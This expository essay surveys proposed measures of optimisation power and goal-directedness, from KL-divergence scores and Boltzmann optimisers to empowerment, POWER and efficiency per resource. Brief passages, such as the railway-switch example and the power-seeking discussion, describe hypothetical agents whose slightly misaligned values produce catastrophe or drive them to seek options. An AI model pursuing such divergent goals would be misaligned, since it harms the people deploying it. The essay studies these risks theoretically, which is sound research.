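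score = the smallest KL divergence of the baseline from any distribution with expected utility at least as high as the action's

Suppose there are two outcomes and each has a baseline probability of 1/2. An action raises the probability of the better one to 3/4. No smaller change would do as well, so the score is

½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = −0.29 + 0.50 = 0.21 bits.

Doing nothing scores zero on this measure but 0.5 bits on the rank-based measure, because the better outcome is worth one bit and happens half the time anyway. The action raises that chance to three quarters, so its rank-based score is 0.75 bits.

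The score uses the least disturbance rather than the actual disturbance, so an action gets no credit for changing the probabilities more than necessary. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, forcing the middle outcome changes the probabilities drastically, but it scores only 0.14 bits because a much milder change, to probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, also gives an expected utility of 3. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the least disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the baseline. The gamble between 0 and 4 scores −0.02 bits, so the measure correctly ranks it below the certain 3.

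Tossing a coin to decide whether to act shows the loss of averaging. In the two-outcome case, acting scores 0.21 bits and not acting scores zero, for an average of 0.10. But the coin toss gives the better outcome a probability of 5/8, which scores only 0.05 bits. The measure can therefore rate how an action changes the probabilities, but it can't score a single observed outcome. This is a serious loss for a measure of rabbits and Corollas, because people usually see one result and have to guess the probabilities behind it.

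A less obvious problem is that the formula gives certainty an infinite score. Raising the better outcome's probability from 1/2 to 0.99 scores only 2.3 bits, but a person who turns a fair coin heads up would outscore every optimiser that leaves anything to chance. This happens because the formula takes the KL divergence from the baseline to the new distribution. If it took the divergence in the other direction, making heads certain would score one bit, as it does on the rank-based measure.

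### Power as a parameter

Two formal papers from 2026 treat an optimiser's power as an input. They assign that power a number and derive what the optimiser will achieve, rather than calculating a score from what it has achieved.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a baseline probability distribution over states of the world, a value for each state and a number *k*, the optimising power, and gives a new distribution. When *k* is zero, the baseline doesn't change. Raising *k* never lowers the expected value, and as *k* grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the most valuable states. The paper's main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's baseline probability by *e* to the power of *k* times its value, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two equally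 likely states have values of 0 and 1, a *k* of 1.1 raises the probability of the better one to about 3/4.

They use this to study what happens when an agent's values differ slightly from those of the people who deploy it. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, the last of which causes a crash. The people value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely and the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser, the expected value for the people is 0.50 at *k* = 0, 0.26 at *k* = 10 and almost zero at *k* = 100.

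*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar parameter, λ, called optimization pressure. The agent chooses a distribution over policies, or ways of behaving, to maximise λ times the expected reward minus the KL divergence from a baseline of policies chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann optimiser, with policies in place of states. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that simply maximises an imperfect reward ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. But with even a little information, some reward function combined with limited pressure does better than the baseline.

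The exponential form also connects these parameters to Garrabrant's idea. Of all the distributions with the same expected value, the Boltzmann optimiser produces the one that disturbs the baseline least, where disturbance is measured as the KL divergence from the new distribution to the baseline. In the two-state example, a *k* of 1.1 corresponds to a disturbance of 0.19 bits.

Changing the units of value changes the parameter but not the bits. If the two values are 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the preferences are the same and the shift to 3/4 still measures 0.19 bits, but *k* is now 0.11. λ depends on the scale of the reward in the same way. Even with a fixed scale, the definition by Cross and colleagues doesn't determine what the numbers mean. Replacing *k* with *k*² would give another valid optimiser, and so would a rule that jumps to the best state as soon as *k* exceeds zero. So a *k*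 of 5 for one agent and 3 for another doesn't show that the first is stronger, unless both use the same scale of value and the same kind of optimiser.

One way to fix the scale is to set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, as Cross and colleagues do in a model with continuous outcomes. But adding a far worse outcome that will never happen then squeezes the other values together, so the same behaviour requires a larger *k*. This hardly matters for the papers' purposes, because they examine what happens to a given agent as the pressure rises. λ is not really a trait of the agent, since it changes whenever the system's designers tighten or loosen the constraint.

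Comparing agents that want different things would be hard even with a better scale. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one given an easy task and the other an impossibly difficult one. Someone could call them equal, because they differ only in what they want, or call the first stronger, because it reaches its goal. The commenter concluded that measures based on utilities can compare only agents with the same utility function. One of the post's authors said he would score the first agent higher, but accepted that such comparisons can be unfair. That approach suits a measure of results, but would be a poor way to decide which agent to hire.

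### Whether optimisation needs utilities at all

Altair now rejects the search for a utility-based measure. In *Draft introduction to optimization*, he says that a system optimises for an ordering, "emphatically not a utility function", and that optimisation is just the system's movement up that ordering. He prefers to use the difference between two scores, which also avoids giving a system credit for doing nothing.

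He thinks utilities belong to agents. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he imagines five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent in state C must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. It can't decide systematically without some idea of how much better E is than D. Gradient descent involves no such choice because it only follows the slope downwards. Neither does natural selection, which produces random mutations, some of which die out.

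One of the post's authors doubted that only agents can have such weights. A ball rolling down a hill might get stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and a utility function could perhaps describe that. But the author admitted it would be somewhat circular to derive a utility function from what a system usually does and then use it to measure how well the system does.

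*some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes a different problem, which occurs even when chance plays no part. A system passes through many states, and someone may want to rate the whole sequence. They can't take an average with only an ordering. They can only pick the state at some position in the ranking, such as the worst, the best or the median, and the choice of position is arbitrary. Converting each state's rank into bits would allow averaging, but it would again treat rarity as value.

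Altair's position seems right for the deterministic systems he works with, which follow a single path. A population of beetles can adapt without weighing gambles, but a person comparing two populations may have to weigh them if each does well in some runs and badly in others. An ordering is still enough for the comparison when one population is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of the ranking. It isn't enough for choosing between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 4, because the sure option is more likely to reach at least 3 and the gamble is more likely to reach 4.

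## Choosing the baseline and identifying the preferences

Someone has to supply a baseline distribution and a set of preferences before calculating a score, whether the score uses a ranking or a utility function. Neither can be observed directly in the system. Armstrong noticed the baseline problem in *How to measure optimisation power*, where he asked what exactly the wiki's "million random tries" were tries at.

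### The same taco under different baselines

Suppose someone wants a taco for lunch and gets one, first in Berkeley and then in the middle of a desert. One baseline counts outcomes. If there are 1,024 possible lunches and a taco is the best of them, the taco scores 10 bits in both places. Another baseline is what the person would have eaten after wandering aimlessly. If wandering leads to a taco one time in eight in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, the taco scores 3 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert.

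The second baseline seems fairer, because getting a taco is much harder in a desert. But it also makes the score depend heavily on the surroundings. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the critic who proposed the taco example found this dependence a bit weird and suspected that the reasoning was circular. To know that tacos are rarer in deserts, one must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal. On this view, finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem.

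That is slightly too strong for tacos, because someone could watch aimless people and count how often they find one. It seems about right for rabbits and Corollas, where there is nothing comparable to watch.

The score also depends on how the observer divides the world into outcomes. If the only outcomes are "taco" and "no taco", the counting baseline gives a taco 1 bit instead of 10. A baseline of probabilities is less sensitive to this, because splitting "no taco" into a thousand other lunches doesn't change how likely a taco is. But a split can still change the score if it separates outcomes that the person ranks differently. Suppose the baseline probability of a taco is 1 in 1,024, and a quarter of tacos come with salsa, which the person prefers. If the person gets a taco with salsa, an observer who records only "taco" gives the lunch 10 bits, while one who also records the salsa gives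 it 12.

Choosing a baseline is even harder for continuous quantities. A farmer wants the largest possible square field, with sides of up to a kilometre, and gets one with sides of 500 metres. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the possible fields are at least as large, so the score is 1 bit. If all areas are equally likely, three quarters are, so the score is 0.42 bits. Both baselines spread the probability evenly, and nothing about the field gives a reason to prefer one.

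### Forgetting the driver

Demski (2023) uses an example of Yudkowsky's to raise a different problem in *Meaning & Agency*. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport. Yudkowsky doesn't know the city, so he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The obvious baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport on time, the friend scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or 15.8 bits.

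But the passenger doesn't believe his friend turns at random. If he is 99% sure they will arrive on time, a baseline taken from his actual beliefs gives the friend only about 0.01 bits. To get the larger score, he has to forget that the friend is an agent but keep everything else he knows, such as the layout of the streets. Demski thinks it may be clear how to do this in many cases, but not in general. He suspects an algorithm for it would need an "agency detector", because one has to identify an agent before one can selectively forget it. If so, the measure could only be used to check agents that somebody has already located.

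Even when it's obvious who the agent is, it isn't clear how much to forget about them. If the passenger forgets only that the friend knows the way, he imagines random turns. If he forgets the friend altogether, he imagines the car staying at the kerb, and the score for reaching the airport is practically unlimited.

It is also not always clear what to count as part of the optimiser. One reader of *Optimization* imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get itself out, so the two will have very different effects on the future. Anyone who wants to call them equally powerful has to count the energy as part of the optimiser. The reader wondered how much of the universe one would have to include before the question had a unique answer.

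In response to a related complaint, a defender of Yudkowsky's measure said that the number measures optimisation but doesn't define it. The defender defined optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. The bits measure how much of this has happened, just as length measures how much of an object there is, even though an object isn't defined as "a thing with length".

This is a good answer to the worry about circularity, because we can tell that a friend is driving without calculating the score. But the comparison with length makes the measure seem more objective than it is. People who use different baselines get different numbers of bits, whereas anyone with an accurate ruler gets the same length.

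An experiment could help observers agree on a baseline. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would have become tidy without it only once in 2,048 times. The robot scores 11 bits. In practice, this baseline comes from someone's beliefs about what would happen without the robot, but observers could measure it instead by repeatedly setting up the same messy room and recording what happens with and without the robot. If they did this often enough, they would settle on similar baselines. They can't do the same for natural selection, because nobody can rerun the Earth's history without it.

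If the room starts in exactly the same state every time and nothing is left to chance, it always ends up the same way without the robot. The baseline probability of a tidy room is then either 0 or 1, so the robot's score is either infinite or zero. The score can fall in between only if something varies, such as the mess, the outcome of chance events or the observer's knowledge.

Another participant in the discussion, who was still working through the mathematics, hoped to define optimisation without an observer, as a fall in the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a system's state. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a complete description of something. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about it. The idea fits many cases, including tidying a room, but a croupier who wants a well-shuffled pack makes the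 order of the cards more complex.

### Paying for the description of a goal

Like the bottle cap that perfectly optimises for behaving like a bottle cap, a coin can be described as an optimiser. If someone flips it 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails, a preference ordering that puts only that string at the top gives the coin 30 bits of optimisation power. Such an ordering exists for every string. In the first comment on *Optimization*, Hanson made the general point that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences. He also found it interesting that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

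Yudkowsky answers that calling something an optimiser should make it easier to predict, and he tests this by message length. Suppose a message records everything a system does. The sender can begin with the system's goal and how powerful it is, then use this information to shorten the rest. Attributing the goal makes sense only if the whole message, including the description of the goal, becomes shorter. In the case of the coin, describing the favoured string takes about 30 bits and listing the flips directly takes only 30, so stating the goal doesn't shorten the message.

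A chess program is a better candidate. Its opponent can try a new opening in every game and have no idea how the program will reply, but can still expect to lose. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, describing a system by its goals works better than explaining it mechanically when people can disturb the system too much to predict its intermediate steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Yudkowsky also counts the observations used to establish that there is an optimiser, identify its preferences and estimate its power. The hypothesis is worthwhile only if it then explains the remaining observations well enough to make up for those already used.

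Yudkowsky gave Hanson two reasons why this usually works. Most things that are useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences long enough to be observed repeatedly, and things of the same kind, such as two humans, often want similar things. Sometimes an observer can even recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who finds alien machinery with flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures can tell that the cables are an extremely good way to carry electricity, whatever the aliens wanted it for.

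The compression test still depends on who applies it. Yudkowsky concedes that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention the human's goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for explaining a system through beliefs and goals. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system "is" an agent. A commenter replied that the same goes for whether anything "is" anything. That seems fair, and it suggests that dependence on an observer is not a problem specific to agents.

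Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, includes the cost of the goal in the score itself. Her baseline is a random program, with shorter programs more probable. For a given goal, the score is roughly

−log₂ P(a random program does at least as well) − the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal.

The subtraction prevents an algorithm that can pursue every goal equally well from appearing more powerful whenever someone gives it a more complicated goal. A program that pursues a goal well usually has to contain a description of it, so good programs for complicated goals are longer and therefore rarer in the baseline. The observer still has to choose a description language, because description lengths depend on it. But switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very strong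 optimisers and a lot for short strings of coin flips.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their first example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Real animals are not perfect, so the method allows for every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. It then picks whichever of these model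 mice best predicts the real one:

MEG = the highest average of log(model's probability of the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of available actions)

If there are several decisions, the differences are added up before averaging. With one decision, the model has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann optimiser, and a parameter β sets how strongly the model mouse favours actions with higher expected utility. In the best model here, the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The natural logarithms of this model's predicted probabilities average −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guesses, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1.

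The unit of utility doesn't affect the score, because the best β adjusts to the unit just as the Boltzmann optimiser's *k* does. The score is zero if the system acts completely at random or can't affect the goal. It can be higher in larger problems, because more decisions or options give a system more chances to reveal its goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. β can be negative, so the model can favour lower utility and predict this mouse's movements perfectly from the position of the cheese. On Yudkowsky's measure the mouse would score zero, since it always ends up with the worst outcome. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident. Anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random behaviour. Without this change, MEG violates the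 requirement in the theorem on utility-based measures that higher expected utility should mean a higher score.

If nobody knows the goal, the method searches a class of utility functions and keeps the highest score. In some cases, it only needs to consider the near future. If a decision can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, a system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as it is towards next week.

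### Tests on a cliff

The experiments took place in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares in between. A wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards, towards the cliff. The goal square gives a reward of 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. The researchers scored the agents for this known reward. They also used a small neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agents' behaviour, and scored the agents for that goal too.

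In one experiment, agents acted at random some fraction of the time. With 10% random actions, the score was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the fitted goal. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were close to zero. The scores fell with more randomness, as one would hope, but the gap between them at 10% is more surprising, because the agent pursues the known reward nine times out of ten. This is probably because the model treats mistakes that lose a lot of reward as much rarer than mistakes that lose little, while a random action is as likely to take the agent towards a cliff as anywhere else. If so, a low score may mean that the system's mistakes don't fit the model, not that it lacks the goal.

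The other experiment varied the difficulty of the task. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal agent each time:

| Goal squares | Score for known reward | Score for fitted goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the known reward falls as the task gets easier, because more ways of behaving do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate effort. This matches the first three rows but not the fourth. The score for the fitted goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal describes its behaviour better than the real one does. In the first row, the fitted goal scored lower than the known reward, which shouldn't happen if the network could represent that reward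 and the search found the best goal. The search can miss the best goal, so it gives only a lower bound.

These are small experiments, and the method has limits that more computing power wouldn't remove. Given enough utility functions, every system that acts without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, which is Hanson's problem again. MEG avoids this by letting the observer exclude the system's actions from what a goal can be about, whereas Kosoy would penalise the complicated goal. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little about the model. But if the observer leaves out something the system does care about, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores, for instance if they differ only in their first move and then spend all their time in different parts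 of the environment.

### Flint's definition and the bottle cap

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* uses a small *target set* of end states and a larger *basin of attraction*, the starting points from which the system reaches the target set despite disturbances. It requires no theory of what the system wants. A clear case is a machine that turns all ten switches up from any of the panel's 1,024 settings, and turns a switch back up whenever someone flips it down. Its target set is the single setting with every switch up, and its basin is all 1,024 settings.

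A standard test of such definitions is the bottle cap, which Daniel Filan discussed in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). As Dovetail describes it, water in an open bottle could go anywhere, while the cap confines it to the small space inside. The cap is a tiny change that drastically reduces the number of possible futures, but people would not normally call it an optimiser. A score in bits can't make this distinction by itself. If water would stay in an open bottle on one in 1,024 bumpy car journeys, a cap that keeps it in scores 10 bits.

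Flint's definition gives the more natural answer, that a capped bottle of water is not an optimising system. Water that starts inside the bottle stays inside, but it doesn't move from a large set of states to a smaller one. If someone spills the water on the floor, the cap doesn't bring it back. The target set and the basin are therefore practically the same size.

The definition more readily counts the ball rolling into a valley as an optimiser, and Dovetail accepts such results. It counts a system as an optimiser if it has an *attractor*, a set of states that nearby states tend to move into, and treats agents as the more interesting kind. It also points out that many physical systems eventually spread out over all the states available to them. Optimisation in such a system can only be temporary, so whether the system counts as an optimiser may depend on how long someone watches it.

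The observer still has to decide which disturbances the system should survive. A tree keeps growing after it loses a branch but not after someone cuts through the trunk. The observer also needs a way to compare the sizes of the two sets, which brings back the question of how to divide up the outcomes. I think this improves on naming a preference, because people can test disturbances directly, unlike preferences, but it doesn't yield a single score.

 

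### What a system could do

Someone who is happiest watching television at home may get their best possible outcome every day. One critic hesitated to say that such a person has much optimisation power. A few researchers avoid this problem by measuring what a system could bring about, regardless of its preferences.

*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it observes afterwards:

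empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of I(actions; next observation)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who can set all ten switches on the panel and then look at it can produce 1,024 distinguishable results, so their empowerment is 10 bits. If five switches jam, it falls to 5 bits. If the lights go out and the person can't tell what they have done, it is zero, even though the switches still work. With the lights on and all ten switches working, their empowerment is 10 bits even if they never touch the panel, but their optimisation power is 10 bits only if they reach the best setting.

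In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues paired empowerment with *plasticity*, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. A machine whose inputs can't affect its outputs has no plasticity. Klyubin's formula for empowerment assumes that the agent chooses its actions without reacting to what it sees along the way. Abel and colleagues allow influence in both directions and measure each separately, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

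They prove that plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than a certain limit, which depends on the available actions and observations and on the period in question. An agent whose plasticity reaches that limit therefore has no empowerment. Roughly, if an agent only copies what it sees, its actions carry nothing new into the world. This matters when empowerment is used as a stand-in for optimisation power, because steering towards a goal usually takes both plasticity and empowerment. The friend driving to the airport, for example, has to watch the road as well as turn the wheel.

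Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep goals but average over many of them. The *average optimal value* of a state is the expected reward a perfect agent could collect starting there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They define POWER as this value adjusted to exclude the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and to keep the total from growing without limit.

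Suppose each place an agent can visit has a random reward between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent can only collect the reward there, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place and stay there, it can choose the better of two rewards, and POWER rises to 2/3. If it can visit the neighbouring place but has to come straight back, POWER is about 0.58 for an agent that values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

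POWER describes the agent's situation, not its skill. The calculation assumes perfect play, so a beginner and a grandmaster have the same POWER in the same chess position. POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards, which the observer must supply. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most distributions, a place that leaves the agent more options has at least as much POWER as one that leaves it fewer. But a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives that dead end the most POWER, because an agent that wants only to be there loses nothing by giving up its other options.

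## Taking resources into account

Optimisation power doesn't take into account the resources an optimiser uses to reach an outcome. A critic in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* thought this made the measure absurd, and didn't see the point of a measure of power that gives the highest score to "a brain-dead algorithm" like exhaustive search. Exhaustive search tries every option and keeps the best one, so it finds the best outcome if the number of options is finite and it has enough time.

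A defender replied that the measure scores outcomes, and exhaustive search reaches a good outcome only if it has enough time. An AI that someone will destroy in a year scores zero if it is still working through its options when the year ends. Suppose a robot tries one combination per second on a lock with 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. It is certain to open the lock within 12.2 days, which scores 20 bits. If the owner comes home after an hour, the robot will have tried only 3,600 combinations, giving it a 0.3% chance of success and an expected score of 0.07 bits.

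The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that exhaustive search would then get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. The defender agreed, and said that a score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract. That seems right, and it answers the complaint about full marks. But it also means that a higher score may reflect only a faster processor or a later deadline.

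Separating the effect of the method from that of the budget requires knowing how the score grows with the budget. Random guessing is a useful reference point. Each additional bit takes twice as many guesses, so the best of *n* guesses scores roughly log₂ *n* bits. A thousand guesses get about 10 bits, a million about 20 and a trillion about 40.

### Dividing by resources

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He included efficiency so that natural selection, which had billions of years to work with, wouldn't look as intelligent as human engineers. He suggested dividing an optimiser's power, measured in bits, by the resources it used. His definition also raises the question of how to average over domains.

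Hanson said that dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense. According to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he wanted a *production function* instead, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. A farm's production function gives the harvest for each combination of land, labour and fertiliser. It also shows how much the harvest rises if the farmer adds only fertiliser. For an optimiser, the output could be bits and the inputs operations, memory and data.

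Yudkowsky admitted that his division was naive. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought that the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with blind guessing supports him. If each guess took one operation, a guesser would also score about 40 bits with a trillion operations, but doubling the operations would add only one bit, and reaching 80 bits would take about 10²⁴ operations.

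Two hypothetical optimisers illustrate another problem. One, the guesser, makes one random guess per operation and keeps the best. The other, the learner, spends its first million operations studying the problem and scores nothing until it has finished. After that, each doubling of its budget adds three bits to its score.

| Budget in operations | Guesser's score in bits | Learner's score in bits |
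|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 0 |
| 1 million | 20 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 60 |

Dividing optimisation power by the resources used gives a system a higher score if it stops early. The guesser gets 10 bits from a thousand operations and 40 from a trillion, so its bits per operation fall by a factor of 250 million, even though the program is the same.

Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson's rates were any less naive, since they also divide an output by an input. In this example they are less naive, because each program's rate doesn't change with the budget. The guesser gains one bit per doubling of the budget, and the learner gains three once it has finished studying. The rates still don't determine which program is better, since the guesser is better below a billion operations and the learner is better above that.

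This is why Yudkowsky conceded that he might have only a partial ordering, based on better performance with the same resources. One optimiser would rank above another only if it did at least as well with every budget and better with some. A faster guesser that scored five bits more in every row would rank above the original guesser, but neither the original guesser nor the learner would rank above the other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank all minds in a single list, but it matters less to someone with a fixed budget, who only has to compare the scores in one row.

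One reader thought the measure should include the ability to use extra resources. He wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even marginally better, or whether the extra information would overwhelm it. A score at a single resource budget can't show which would happen.

### More than one resource

The table includes only one resource, but real optimisers use time, memory, data, money and energy (a brain needs far less energy than a data centre). If one system is faster and another needs less memory, adding up their resources requires an exchange rate between time and memory.

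Economists can use market prices to value resources. Yudkowsky complained that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will get stupid valuations. Prices also don't help measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because they are set within that economy, and a more capable one might have very different prices.

The exchange rate between resources could instead come from inside the optimiser. AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-designed AI would balance its resources so that it could never raise its expected utility by moving a unit of computing power from one task to another. Expected utility would then work like a currency within the AI. But an observer can't assume that the AI is well designed. If it values one unit of memory as much as two units of processing, memory may be that valuable, or the AI may be bad at using its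 processor.

Some inputs and outputs can't be added up. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Yudkowsky asked how much resource he had used if he wrote a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, none of which could replace another. A reader proposed defining a resource as something that can serve several goals, where using it for one leaves less for the others. By this definition, the hours spent writing are a resource, but the memories aren't, because the writer still has them afterwards.

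The same reader drew the odd but reasonable conclusion that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. It makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent uses its resources to satisfy all its goals together, because the agent has nothing else to save them for.

These difficulties affect the division more than the production function, which can list memory and processing separately without adding them up. Hanson's approach has a different weakness because it depends on data that someone has to collect. As Yudkowsky pointed out, everything we know about the market value of intelligence comes from differences between humans, so we have no such data for other species.

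### Easy and difficult targets

Even with equal budgets, the measure has a problem, because a rare outcome can be easy to reach. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrated this to Yudkowsky with two tasks. One is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other is to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet composing a song takes far more work than producing the uniform string, which needs only a few lines of code.

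Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching, as he had about the landscapes with one hill and many. People see the solution for the uniform string at once, so they don't notice the mental work of inventing the program. For someone who tried random strings and learned only whether each was right or wrong, the uniform string would be the harder target.

Another reader objected that this changes the problem. If the searcher also learned how good each attempt was, such as how many neighbouring bits matched, it could improve the string one bit at a time, and the string would again be much easier than the song. The order of the search also matters, because an exhaustive search that starts with all zeros succeeds on its first try.

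Yudkowsky preferred to discuss the difficulty of finding an algorithm that searches the space well, rather than the difficulty of the search itself. Natural selection would move down a smooth slope in small steps, while a human would look at how the slope curves and jump ahead. He saw no reason to treat the ease of either method as inherent to the slope.

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, give a formal measure that fits this idea quite well:

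difficulty = the smallest value of ℓ(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*) for any program *p* that solves the problem

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits and *t*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. The length is added to the logarithm of the time because of how long a random search for the program would take. Someone who wrote programs at random would hit on a particular program of length ℓ about once in 2^ℓ tries. If each try ran for *t* steps, the whole search would take 2^ℓ × *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ *t*.

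In the sum, knowledge and search are also interchangeable. Suppose a problem has 2²⁰ candidate answers. A program that checks them all takes about 2²⁰ steps, which adds 20 bits to the difficulty. A program that already contains the answer takes very few steps, but it is typically about 20 bits longer.

If a program only had to print the right answer, every problem with a short answer would look easy. Alpcan and colleagues therefore require the program to print a proof as well, which someone else can check quickly. In one of their examples, the task is to find the *x* between −1 and 1 that makes 3*x*² + *x* largest. The program has to print "1" and show that the maximum must lie either at an end of the range or where the slope is zero, at *x* = −1/6, and that the value at 1 is larger than the other two. The proof takes only a few lines, so the problem is easy.

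Their definition covers numerical problems, but the same reasoning helps with the earlier comparison between subtraction and logical formulas. Suppose each task has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers and only one is right, so success at either scores 1,000 bits. Subtraction takes a short program and perhaps a few thousand steps, so its difficulty is the length of that program plus about 12 bits. For a hard enough formula, there may be no better method than trying all the answers or writing the right one into the program, and either way the difficulty is about 1,000 bits.

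The measure still can't be applied to Ord's song, because nobody can write a checkable proof that a tune is pleasant. Alpcan and colleagues also say that it doesn't account for computing resources such as parallel processors, and that nobody has yet developed practical ways to estimate it. The measure describes the problem rather than the optimiser. The best possible program sets the difficulty, even if nobody has found it, so the measure can show that a 1,000-bit score was easy to get, but not how close a particular mind came to the easiest way of getting it.

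### How fast natural selection works

Natural selection was Yudkowsky's main reason for caring about efficiency. He estimated that it had used 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and claimed that human engineers with the same resources would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. Nobody can test this claim, but selection is certainly much better than blind guessing, because 10⁴⁴ random guesses would achieve only about 146 bits of optimisation.

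Biologists have estimated how many bits selection has achieved. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, which is very close to the definition of optimisation power. For example, suppose one of 1,024 microbes carries a new version of a gene. If the version doesn't affect survival, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually taking over the population. If selection makes the takeover certain, the population gains ten bits.

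Kimura showed that the rate of information gain is proportional to the *substitutional load*, which is the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces the old one. He used a load of 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. With one generation a year, that comes to about 1.4 × 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. He estimated the total to be on the order of 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, assuming evolution proceeded at its standard rate.

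Yudkowsky reached a similar rate in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* by counting children. If a couple has 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average all but two die or fail to reproduce. Cutting 16 possibilities to two amounts to three bits. He put mammals at roughly one bit per generation, because selection doesn't always remove the less fit. That one bit is the total for all the genetic variants under selection in the population.

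Phil Goetz counted differently and got a much larger number. Dividing *n* organisms into a fitter half and a less fit half takes about *n* bits, so selection in a population of 1,000 could provide 1,000 bits per generation. If the organisms compete in pairs, the 500 contests provide one bit each.

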